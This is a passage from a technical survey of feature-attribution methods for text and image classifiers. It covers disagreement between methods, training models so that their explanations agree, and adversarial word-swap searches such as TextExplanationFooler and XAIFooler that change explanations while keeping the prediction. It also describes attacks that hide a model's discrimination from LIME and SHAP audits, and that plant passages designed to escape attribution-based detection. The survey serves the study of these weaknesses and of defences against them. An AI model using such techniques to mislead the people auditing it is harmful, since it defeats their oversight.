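The formula for averaging assumes that there is one true score to estimate. Occlusion and Shapley values measure different quantities on "not good", so they have no such score in common. Their average is −3.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "good", which measures neither quantity. The −0.25 is a weighted average of the effect of "good" with and without "not". The case with "not" gets a weight of three quarters, which nobody had a reason to choose.

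The average has lower infidelity, which means that its scores better predict the effect of a random deletion. How well scores predict that effect is a third question, and an analyst who is interested in it can reasonably use a combination optimized for low infidelity. The analyst should then tell readers what the scores were optimized for, because they might otherwise take the optimized score of 0 for "good" to mean that the model ignores the word.

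In their August 2026 audit of a credit-risk system, Pratama and Tseng used a model they had built to predict loan defaults from tabular data on 32,581 applications. They averaged its SHAP and LIME scores, expecting agreement to suppress each method's quirks. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but their rankings of those eight had a Kendall correlation of only 0.43 and a Spearman correlation of 0.52, neither statistically significant. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

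They conclude that averaging such rankings produces "a third ranking that is not the consensus of anything", and that reporting the shared features without an order would be more defensible. Sharing eight features is also weaker agreement than it sounds, because the model has only 17 features and two random top-ten lists would share about six. Some of the disagreement over order may come from the samples, since the SHAP ranking summarizes 100 applicants and the LIME ranking only 50. A lender that has to state its principal reasons would also need some way to choose among the eight features.

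The system passed its combined scores to a small language model, which wrote an explanation for the loan officer. In one case, an applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow the same amount, and the model being explained estimated a 94% chance of default. The explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, although all three had negative combined scores, meaning that they lowered the risk. It didn't mention the size of the loan, which had by far the highest score. This is a single case, and the language model may be more responsible for the error than the averaging. Still, SHAP's score for income was about as likely to be positive as negative across applicants, and the combined scores didn't show this.

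Given these objections, it is sensible to combine only methods that share a target and to report the range of their results. Sarpong and Commey require methods to share the same mathematical choices before they are compared, and this condition makes sense for averaging too. Four LIME runs with identical settings meet it, and because their sampling errors are independent, averaging them cuts the variance to a quarter. An analyst who still wants to show occlusion and Shapley values together can report ranges of −4 to −2.5 for "not" and −1 to 0.5 for "good". The second range includes zero, so the sign for "good" depends on the question being asked. These ranges aren't confidence intervals, though, because methods with a shared bias can give similar but wrong values.

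*GRANITE* (Fumagalli et al., 2026) makes different explanations agree better without averaging them. Its method, for tabular data, repeatedly splits the inputs into regions where interactions and dependencies between features have less influence. In the running example, the analyst could treat texts with and without "not" separately. Every method would then give "good" an effect of −1 in texts with "not" and 2 in texts without it. Two scores are harder to display than one, but they show the effect of negation, which the average hides.

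### Training a model so that methods agree

Developers who control the training can change the model instead of the explanations. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a reward for agreement between two attribution methods to the usual training objective:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu \cdot \text{Spearman} + (1-\mu)\cdot \text{Pearson}\big]$$

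The setting $\lambda$ controls how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the reward between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement.) The experiments used small neural networks trained on three tables with six or seven features, and rewarded agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

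On housing data, the share of feature pairs that those two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose for methods that weren't in the training objective, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the networks had learned to produce agreement through uninformative explanations. They added random columns to the tables and tested whether the explanations ignored them, as good explanations should. LIME put at least one random column in its top five for 11.8% of the electricity examples after normal training and 9.1% after training for agreement, compared with over 98% expected by chance. This rules out plainly meaningless explanations, but it doesn't test whether the methods rank the useful features correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they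 had no true scores for comparison.

Training for agreement also made the networks more linear. This is unsurprising, because a linear network has a constant gradient, so the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along a path. Linearity alone wasn't enough, since another technique made the networks similarly linear but barely improved agreement.

Making a model easier to explain may remove something useful from it. If the sentiment model lost its interaction term and became $-a + 2b$, then occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would all give "not" −1 and "good" 2. All three explanations would be faithful to the new model, but the model would give "not good" a positive score of 1. If negation is rare in the test data, this error could go unnoticed because average accuracy would fall only slightly.

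Jukić and colleagues raised agreement between attribution methods on text classifiers without rewarding it directly. Their more effective technique for DistilBERT, called tying, penalizes the model when a token's hidden representation moves far from its original embedding. On four tasks, tying raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.28–0.36 to 0.51–0.60 and changed F1 scores by no more than 0.02. Conicity, which penalizes a model for giving all positions in a text similar representations, improved agreement for DistilBERT on only two of the tasks.

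Jukić and colleagues argue that low agreement between methods and unfaithful attention both occur because information about different words gets mixed together inside the model. This fits Edin and colleagues' suspicion about punctuation, and it gives some reason to expect that tying makes attributions more faithful as well as more similar. But higher agreement can't confirm that they are more faithful, because the methods might now share an error. A better test would be to plant a token that determines the label, train the model with and without tying, and check whether the methods rank that token first more often with tying.

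## Searching for inputs that change the explanation but not the answer

Attribution methods that agree on one input can still give very different scores after a small rewording. Testing a few random changes shows how much an explanation typically varies, but people who rely on it may need to know how much it can change at worst. Researchers look for this worst case by searching for adversarial perturbations, small changes to the input that keep the model's answer the same but change the explanation as much as possible. They often call such a search an attack because someone could use it to mislead. For example, the writer of an abusive post could choose words that make a moderation system's explanation highlight something harmless.

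### The first searches, on images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced the idea with image classifiers. They looked for pairs of pictures that look the same to a person and get the same label, but have very different attributions. With $\delta$ as the change to a picture $x$, and $D$ as a measure of how far two attributions differ, the problem is

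$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x),\, A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value and the same label}$$

The search finds the direction to move each pixel value that changes the explanation most, moves the value half a unit that way, and repeats this 300 times, keeping the change within $\epsilon$. It then returns the picture whose explanation changed most among those that kept the label.

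They used three versions of $D$. The first lowers the scores of the most important pixels, the second moves the centre of the heat map, and the third concentrates the scores in a region that the attacker chooses. In one example of the third, a network labelled a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the change, but the attribution moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the first two versions on 512 ImageNet photographs, with saliency, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients as the attribution methods. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after this change, so the explanations were unstable even without a search. The searches changed the explanations far more than the random changes did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

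### How an explanation can jump while the output stays still

A simple function, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, shows the effect. At (1, 0.99) the output is 1, and saliency gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but the scores are swapped. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as saliency at both points. The Shapley values change only slightly, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505, but their ranking also reverses.

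Sarpong and Commey give the general reason, which they credit to a 2019 paper by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues. A network with ReLU activations is made of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries, even though its output is continuous there. The constant gradient also makes the search harder, because small steps within a piece don't change it and so don't show which direction to search. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

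They also argue that large inputs are especially vulnerable. Take a model $S = g(w^\top x)$, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a curved function $g$. Its gradient is $w\,g'(w^\top x)$, and a small change $\delta$ to the input changes each feature's score by the relative amount

$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Many tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large one. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, then $w^\top\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For $n$ equal weights whose squares add up to 1, $\sum_i |w_i|$ is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000.

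However, the relative change is the same for every feature, so in this simple model neither the ranking nor any feature's share of the total can change. A new ranking requires a network that combines several weighted sums, as in the example with the maximum. In the experiments, explanations of small pictures from another dataset, CIFAR-10, were harder to change than those of ImageNet photographs, which fits the argument about size, but the networks also differed.

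### The same search with words

Pixel values can change by half a unit, but words cannot, and a slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't belong to any word that an attacker could type. Meaning is another difficulty. A reader won't notice a pixel that is slightly brighter, whereas replacing one word can reverse a sentence, and then the explanation ought to change. For text, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x'}\; d\big(A(f,x,s),\, A(f,x',s)\big)$$

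subject to three constraints on the new text $x'$:

- the model gives it the same label as $x$
- its meaning is close enough to that of $x$
- it differs from $x$ in at most a fraction $\rho$ of the words

There are too many candidate inputs to try them all. If each of ten words in a text can stay the same or change to one of 15 synonyms, there are $16^{10}$ versions, about a trillion. The published searches are greedy, which means they choose one word at a time and don't revisit earlier choices. They can therefore miss swaps that have a large effect only when made together. If a search fails to change an explanation much, a better search might still succeed.

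Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2023 and concerns classifiers that are tiny by today's standards, with at most about 125 million parameters in the main experiments.

### TextExplanationFooler

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, developed a search called TextExplanationFooler, which works as follows:

1. Replace each word in turn with an embedding of zeros, and measure how much the explanation changes. Sort the words by this amount, largest first.
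2. Take the first word on the list, skipping common function words such as "the". Find its 15 nearest neighbours among word embeddings that have been adjusted to place synonyms close together.
3. Remove candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if the label changes.
5. Keep the candidate that changes the explanation most, provided it changes it more than the best version so far.
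6. Move on to the next word, and stop when the fraction of changed words reaches the limit.

The distance between explanations is $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is Pearson's correlation, so it is 0 for identical patterns of scores and 1 for opposite ones. The search substitutes words but never inserts or deletes them, so it can compare the scores position by position.

In one example, a news article describes how Romanians tried to persuade Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, to put a military base there. The search changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", "location" to "places" and "romania" to "rumania". The classifier's probability for "World" news fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores was −0.07. But the first swap names a different politician, which changes the meaning of the text. TextExplanationFooler relies on the embeddings and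 the part-of-speech filter to preserve meaning, and doesn't directly check the meaning of the whole text. Ivankay and colleagues measured the similarity of the texts afterwards with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into numbers representing its meaning, and found that it stayed above 0.7 in most cases.

The experiments used five datasets of news articles and reviews, with six types of classifier trained on each: a convolutional network, an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, and three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). The explanations came from saliency, Integrated Gradients and, for the four classifiers that have it, attention. For every combination of dataset, classifier and explanation method, the search lowered the correlation more than random swaps did. None of the six types was clearly more robust than the others under saliency or Integrated Gradients.

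Picking the best synonym matters more than choosing which words to replace. The search did nearly as well as the full version when it chose words at random but still picked the best synonym for each. With carefully chosen words and random synonyms, it did little better than swapping at random. An analyst could therefore save computation by skipping the careful choice of words, which requires one explanation for every word in the text.

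The researchers separately attacked the weights of each of BERT's 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, changing up to 20% of the words. The weights in later layers tended to be more fragile, while heads within a layer were about equally robust. Ivankay and colleagues leave the reason open. A plausible explanation is that every position in a late layer already contains information from many words, so replacing one word can affect the weights throughout the text.

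### How much a search adds to random swaps

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, developed a similar search, ExplainFooler, at about the same time. It orders the words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction, then tries up to 50 synonyms for each. For comparison, the researchers also picked versions at random from the candidates that passed all the constraints. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between old and new explanations for DistilBERT on short film reviews, when the search maximizes the straight-line (L2) distance between the two lists of scores:

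| Words swapped | Integrated Gradients, random | Integrated Gradients, search | LIME, random | LIME, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 10–20% | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 30–40% | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 40–50% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

With under 10% of the words swapped, the search lowered the correlation for Integrated Gradients from 1 to 0.65, while a random choice lowered it to 0.80. More than half of the drop would therefore have occurred without a search. On news articles the search added even less, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.86 for a random choice. The LIME results also include some of LIME's own variation between runs, because the researchers used only 500 altered copies per explanation.

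A model's output probabilities can change a lot while its label stays the same. In one example, DistilBERT gives "a sometimes tedious film" a probability of 0.98 for "negative". Replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" lowers this only to 0.97, but then replacing "film" with "flick" lowers it to 0.86, and replacing "sometimes" with "occasionally" lowers it to 0.57. By then the model is close to switching labels, so a new explanation is less surprising. Such drops in probability can't account for all of the instability, though. RoBERTa's average probability for the correct label was still 0.98 after four swaps, yet when the search swapped under 10% of the words, it changed RoBERTa's explanations about as much as DistilBERT's.

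Sinha and colleagues also attacked a BERT model that had been trained on adversarial examples, which are texts altered to make it give wrong answers. With under 10% of the words swapped, its Integrated Gradients explanations had a correlation of 0.53 with the originals, compared with 0.73 when the swaps were chosen at random. This kind of training therefore doesn't guarantee stable explanations. The researchers report no results for an ordinary BERT, so it's unclear whether the training made the explanations more or less stable.

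ExplainFooler can also maximize the change in a text's location of mass, the average position of its words weighted by their scores:

$$\text{LOM} = \frac{\sum_t t\, a_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

The location of mass is a risky target for methods with signed scores, because positive and negative scores can cancel in its denominator. For example, if two words at positions 0 and 1 have scores of 1 and −0.9, their location of mass is −9. Changing the second score to −1.1 moves the location to 11, although the explanation is nearly the same.

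### Misspellings and other small edits

Synonyms aren't the only way to change a text slightly. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, compared four kinds of edit on 872 sentences from film reviews, using RoBERTa and Integrated Gradients. They counted an attack as successful if the label stayed the same and the similarity between the two explanations fell below a threshold:

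| Edit | Success rate | Words changed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86.0% | 1.8 |
| Synonym | 67.1% | 1.6 |
| Different form of the same word | 39.5% | 2.0 |
| Deletion | 32.1% | 3.0 |

The first row is probably the most worrying, because a typing error such as "astoumding" for "astounding" leaves the meaning clear to a reader. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers misspelled the highest-scoring words and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. A misspelled word also splits into different tokens, some of which may carry little meaning for the model, so the credit has to go to other tokens.

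Atmakuri and colleagues tried three sources of synonyms. WordNet, a dictionary database, lists synonyms for each sense of a word but doesn't identify which sense a sentence uses, so "last year's taxes" became "endure year's taxes". BERT predicts a hidden word from the rest of the sentence, without access to the word itself, so its suggestions often fit the sentence but are unrelated to the original word. They chose the same kind of synonym embeddings as Ivankay and Sinha.

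### Swaps that work on other models and methods

An attacker may not know which model or attribution method a company uses. Ivankay and colleagues therefore took texts that TextExplanationFooler had altered for one model and method, and measured how much the explanations changed under others. The altered texts changed the explanations more than random word swaps did, and with about 10% of the words changed, some lowered the average Pearson correlation by about 0.4 more. They had much less effect than texts altered specifically for the model and method in use.

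One altered text can change several methods' explanations together, so agreement between methods offers limited protection. This fits the theory that some of the instability comes from the altered texts themselves. If a swap replaces a common word with an odd one, many models may respond differently to it, whatever the attribution method.

Ivankay and colleagues also tested a fixed list of word swaps that requires no access to the model during the attack. They ran the full search on half of each test set, recorded the most common replacement for each word, and applied these replacements to the other half, starting with the most frequent. These swaps lowered the correlation more than random swaps did. However, they built the list from counts across all the models and methods in the study, so the experiment doesn't show that the list would work on an unfamiliar model.

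Many of the listed swaps are also poor synonyms. They include "cinematographic" for "movie", "whopping" for "great" and "wicked" for "bad" in film reviews, and "tar" for "oil" in news articles. A moderator would notice most of these. Because the attack never queries the model, it also can't check that the label has stayed the same.

### Explanation change per unit of input change

TextExplanationFooler gives a search the same credit for a large change in the explanation whether the altered text is nearly identical to the original or barely makes sense. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, correct this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

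$$k(x) = \max_{x'}\; \frac{d\big(A(f,x,s),\, A(f,x',s)\big)}{d_{\text{text}}(x, x')}$$

The maximum covers only nearby texts with the same label. A high $k$ means that a small edit can change the explanation a lot. The average $k$ over a dataset measures how fragile a method is on a given model. The idea comes from the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change.

For the denominator, they use either the difference in meaning, as measured by a sentence encoder, or the relative increase in perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model (here GPT-2). They also count new grammatical errors.

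Their search, TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), orders the words as TextExplanationFooler does, but gets its 15 candidates per word from DistilBERT, which predicts them from the surrounding text. For the sentence "press the delete key", TextExplanationFooler treated "press" as a noun and produced "newspaper the delete key", which had a similarity in meaning to the original of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 between the two sentences' explanations. TEA produced "hit the delete key", with a similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of −0.05.

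The change in explanation is 0.2 for the first text and 0.525 for the second. Dividing by one minus the similarity gives $k$ values of about 1 and 26. (The paper reports 1.1 and 30, presumably from unrounded similarities. Its formula halves the denominator, which would double both values, but the published numbers fit the version without halving.) A weakness of $k$ is that it depends heavily on tiny differences in the denominator. If the encoder had given the second text a similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.98, $k$ would have doubled without any change in the explanation.

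TEA raised the estimates of $k$ for most combinations of the same datasets, classifiers and attribution methods, by 30–50% with sentence encoders and by 50–150% with perplexity. The gain with perplexity is larger partly because TEA uses replacement words that one language model predicts from the context, and these are likely to have low perplexity under another. TEA also changed the explanations more, so its advantage doesn't come only from the denominator. The published algorithm chooses each swap only by how much it changes the explanation.

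Predicting words from the context can change a text's meaning, a drawback that Atmakuri and colleagues noticed. In a sports article, TEA changed "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The sentence encoder gave the two articles a similarity of 0.97, and the correlation between their explanations was only 0.02. But the new headline describes a different contest, so a reader would expect the explanation to change at least somewhat. A sentence encoder can't yet replace a person who checks whether two texts mean the same.

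### Leaving the most important words alone

All these searches are allowed to replace the words that the explanation ranked highest. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) object in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* that this makes a changed explanation unsurprising. If "tedious" was the main reason for a prediction and a search removes it, the list of reasons has to change. Their search, XAIFooler, must keep the top $k$ words in the text, and those words must still appear somewhere in the new explanation.

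XAIFooler targets LIME. It sets aside the top $k$ words and common function words, and orders the rest by how much deleting each one changes the prediction. It then tries synonyms with the same part of speech, keeping a swap only if it makes the new explanation less similar to the original and meets the constraints on label, meaning and number of edits. The paper's main text gives the limit on edits as 10% of the words, while an appendix gives it as 20%.

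In one example, a classifier read a patient's description of a skin rash and joint pain and predicted peptic ulcers. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" did not affect the medical content or the predicted diagnosis, but it moved "joint" from third place in the explanation to eleventh.

The search has to compare two ranked lists that may contain different words, since every swap removes one word and adds another. Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap, which allows this and lets them concentrate most of the weight on the top of the list. They compared it with searches guided by the L2 distance and the location of mass, using BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The table shows what share of the top words were still in the top $k$ afterwards, averaged over the three models, so lower values mean a more successful attack:

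| Search | Film reviews, top 5 | Symptom descriptions, top 3 | Short sentences, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Location of mass | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| L2 distance | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Rank-biased overlap (XAIFooler) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

XAIFooler did best on the two datasets with longer texts, but the effect is smaller than the example suggests. On film reviews, an average of 3.7 of the top five words stayed in the top five, compared with 4.0 after random swaps and 4.1 when the researchers ran LIME again on the same text. The test also gives XAIFooler an advantage over the other searches, because XAIFooler optimizes a measure that concentrates on the same top words that the test counts. On the short sentences, XAIFooler and the L2 search were about equally effective, but XAIFooler's altered texts were closer in meaning to the originals. XAIFooler's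 texts still read less naturally than the originals, with two to four times the perplexity.

The location of mass did worse than random swaps. Burger and colleagues report that a few swaps often shifted this measure by more than half the length of the text, without any real change in the ranking.

The choice of similarity measure also affects how unstable a method appears. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, found that some measures are so sensitive that they exaggerate instability. For instance, if a search replaces "film" with "movie" and the new word takes the same place in the ranking, a measure that treats the two words as unrelated will still record a difference. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) addresses this by counting synonyms as partial matches, and concludes that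 some earlier findings of instability may be inaccurate.

XAIFooler can also exploit the way LIME defines a feature. The version of LIME that the researchers used treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and deletes them together. In a hateful post that already contained "thinking", XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", which moved "thinking" from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking. The feature now covered two words instead of one, so part of its rise may come from the larger deletion.

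### Access, cost and constraints

None of the text searches uses the model's gradients to choose a swap. For each altered text, they need only the label or probabilities and a new explanation. Ivankay and colleagues therefore call their searches black-box, while Burger and colleagues object that gradient-based explanations require full access to the model. Both are right, because an attacker can run TextExplanationFooler against a service that displays Integrated Gradients scores but can't compute those scores if the service returns only text. The attacker can compute a LIME explanation from the model's probabilities.

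| Search | Attribution methods tested | Replacements | Most words changed | Explanations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainFooler | Integrated Gradients, LIME | 50 nearest synonyms | 50% | up to 50 per word tried |
| TextExplanationFooler | saliency, Integrated Gradients, attention | 15 nearest synonyms | 40% | one per word, then up to 15 per word tried |
| TEA | saliency, Integrated Gradients, attention | 15 words predicted from context | 40% | one per word, then up to 15 per word tried |
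| XAIFooler | LIME | synonyms, but not for the top words | 10% or 20% | one per candidate |

Most of the computation goes into the explanations. For a news article of 45 words, TextExplanationFooler needs 45 explanations to order the words and up to 75 more to try replacements for five of them. With Integrated Gradients at 50 steps, that is about 6,000 gradient computations. TEA also runs DistilBERT, but it hides several words at once, which keeps its running time close to that of TextExplanationFooler. XAIFooler was slow because each LIME explanation took 1,500 to 4,500 runs of the classifier. Sentences averaging 11 words took three to seven minutes each on one graphics card.

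An attacker who controls the model can make the explanation misleading without changing the input. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP. A dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the incomplete ones these methods use, so the explanation doesn't show the discrimination. Searching for better swaps wouldn't reveal the attack, because the explanation may be stable and still misleading.

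The reverse attack changes the model's answer but keeps the explanation the same. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) points out that this attack could hide that someone has manipulated the input, and that most theoretical work on robust attribution covers only attacks that preserve the answer.

### Recent searches and generative models

Recent methods for images need less access to the model than that of Ghorbani and colleagues. *eXIAA* (2025) does not need to know the model's structure or weights. It changes a picture in a single step, using the explanation of another picture from the class the model ranked second. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) attacks vision-language models such as CLIP, which match pictures with text, with only partial access to the model. Its changes are too small to see. They also carry over to other model designs and explanation methods, as TextExplanationFooler's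 swaps did to a lesser degree. *eXIAA* suggests that its approach could extend to text, where the changes would have to be whole words or characters.

Some searches have used models that can generate text. An Oxford master's thesis, *Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2022), included T5 and GPT-2, but trained them for classification tasks such as judging sentiment. *AttnTrace* (2025) tested an attack on a generative model, meant to make a planted passage cause a chosen answer while receiving little attention. Lowering the attention enough to escape detection was difficult.

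A search like TextExplanationFooler would require a lot of computation on a generative model. For a 200-word prompt with a limit of 20 changes, it would need 200 explanations to order the words and up to 300 to try replacements. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps would need up to 25,000 gradient computations to produce these explanations, even if the target is a single output token, while AttnLRP would need about 500 backward passes. The model would also have to answer up to 300 altered prompts so that the search could discard any that changed the answer.

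## What a changed explanation shows, and how to test generated text

When a search changes an explanation without changing the model's answer, blaming the attribution method depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs must be unfaithful. Ivankay and colleagues rely on this assumption to justify TextExplanationFooler.

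Jacovi and Goldberg present it as an assumption behind other researchers' tests and leave open whether it is valid. They note that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one bad pair of inputs can disprove it, while a proof would require checking a very large number of pairs. But they expect every method to have some bad pairs, so finding one is weak evidence against a method. How often such pairs occur and how much their explanations differ matter more.

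### When a faithful explanation should change

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "tedious", 0.90 if it contains "overlong" but not "tedious", and 0.50 otherwise. It doesn't recognize the rarer word "wearisome". Replacing "tedious" with "wearisome" hardly changes the meaning of a review, but it reverses the occlusion scores:

| Review | "tedious" or "wearisome" | "overlong" |
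|---|---|---|
| "tedious and overlong" | 0.05 | 0 |
| "wearisome and overlong" | 0 | 0.40 |

The probability of "negative" falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, and both explanations are correct. The classifier reached the same verdict by another route.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) objects that attacks on attribution methods may change the model's computation as well as the explanation. Changes too subtle for people to notice can make a model give a different answer with high confidence, so they can alter its computation a great deal. Some subtle changes probably alter the computation without changing the answer, and a faithful method should then give different scores. The objection is sound, but it shows only that a changed explanation might be right. Anyone who defends a method this way still needs evidence that the model's computation changed.

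*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives some evidence on how often ordinary rewording changes the route. An attribution graph maps the internal features, or patterns of activity, that contributed to an output. For each of 97 entities, such as Dallas, the researchers wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer and compared the graphs. The activation patterns of individual features had a stability above 0.90 in all four subject areas, and the token on which a feature was most active matched 85–98% of the time.

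The premise therefore seems a reasonable default for simple factual prompts. However, these were ordinary rewordings, not ones found by searching for the worst case. A feature can also be equally active in two prompts but contribute different amounts to the two answers.

Stability has practical value even when the premise fails. Someone who learns that "overlong" had no effect on the output for one review will probably expect the same for a nearly identical one. In the example, that expectation would be wrong even though the explanation was faithful. Instability is therefore a reason not to generalize from an explanation, whether or not the method made a mistake.

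### When the meaning has changed

The premise doesn't apply if the altered text means something else. For example, TextExplanationFooler swapped "rumsfeld" for "clinton", and if the classifier was using the name, a faithful explanation ought to change. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) gives a medical example. A patient describes a scaly rash on the "back, elbows, and knees", and a search changed "knees" to "hips". The new text passed every automatic check, but the location of a rash can matter for a diagnosis.

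Some edits are less likely than others to change a text's meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM software tool with 68 small edits, most of which give the same result every time. Tran used a language model to check whether the original and edited texts meant the same. It classed the meaning as unchanged in every pair where the edit affected only the formatting, a convention such as the style of quotation marks, or the spaces and quotation marks around the text, but in only 74% of pairs where the edit changed words, for example with typos or synonyms. The evaluation used only 313 pairs, so the figures for each type are rough.

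Adding a few spaces is a useful complement to synonym swaps because it changes the model's input with little doubt that the meaning stays the same. Tran describes such padding as the most disruptive type of edit in practice.

### Comparing only inputs with similar scores

Most searches require only that the label stay the same, which allows the model's confidence to fall a long way. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that this confuses weaknesses of the attribution method with weaknesses of the model. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), compares explanations only between inputs that have similar logits for the predicted class:

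$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\lVert A(x) - A(x')\rVert_2\big] \quad \text{with } |s(x) - s(x')| \le \delta \text{ and } \lVert x - x'\rVert_2 \le \rho$$

Here $s$ is the logit, and a lower OSR means more stable explanations. OSR averages over similar inputs, while an adversarial search looks for the worst case.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) had already proposed a similar test for images, with the stricter condition that the logits of all classes stay nearly the same. The change to the image itself could be large.

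Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. To find similar inputs, they trained a separate generative adversarial network for each picture, in which one network generates pictures and another classifies pictures as real or generated. For comparison, they made copies of a picture with random noise added. Noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made the classifier mislabel about half the copies, although they were numerically close to the original.

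They also trained two classifiers on each dataset, one properly and one for only one or two passes through the data. On the small photographs, the classifiers were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both classifiers, but an older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate classifier and fourth for the inaccurate one.

This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. The OSR formula doesn't rescale the scores, so halving all of a method's scores halves its OSR. If some methods produce smaller scores than others, the methods could rank in the same order for any classifier.

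The experiments also allowed the outputs to differ considerably, because Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high $\delta$ (5 in their examples). If the other logits don't change, lowering a logit by 5 reduces a probability of 0.999 to 0.87. The training formula, as printed, penalizes pictures whose logit is too close to the original's, which is the opposite of what the definition requires.

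Even a very small $\delta$ would not guarantee that the model computed its output in the same way. For example, the output of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ can stay exactly the same while the input that determines it changes. OSR therefore reduces the confusion caused by changes in the output, but not the confusion caused by changes in how the model computes it.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable and had higher fidelity. They ask whether stability and fidelity trade off against each other. They may, since averaging over noisy copies of the input can hide real changes in the model's response. But their fidelity test sets groups of pixels to a baseline value and checks whether the sum of those pixels' scores predicts the effect. This favours methods designed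 to measure the effect of removing pixels over SmoothGrad, which measures slopes.

An analyst can apply the same idea to text by discarding rewordings that change the target score by more than a small amount. The choice of scale matters, because a change that is small in probability can be fairly large in logits. In the Rumsfeld example, the probability of "World" news fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the odds fell from 99:1 to about 32:1.

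### Noise in the explanation

An explanation can also change when the text and the model stay the same. Burger and colleagues ran LIME on unchanged texts, using 1,000 to 7,000 altered copies of each, and compared the results with an explanation from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82.0% for short sentences, 84.0% for symptom descriptions and 71.5% for film reviews. These figures probably overstate the noise at the default setting, because some runs used far fewer copies. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so a run with 500 copies, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, has about three times the error of one with 5,000.

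Without this noise floor, an analyst can badly misjudge an attack's effect. Rerunning LIME on the same text produced about two thirds of XAIFooler's apparent effect on film reviews.

Noise also biases the search. A search keeps the version with the most different explanation, so it favours versions whose explanations came out different by chance. Suppose repeated runs on one text have an average similarity of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 100 such runs would typically be about 0.70, so a search through 100 harmless edits would appear to have found a weakness. To avoid this, the analyst can explain the selected version again with new random samples and report only the new result.

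### The similarity measure and the search

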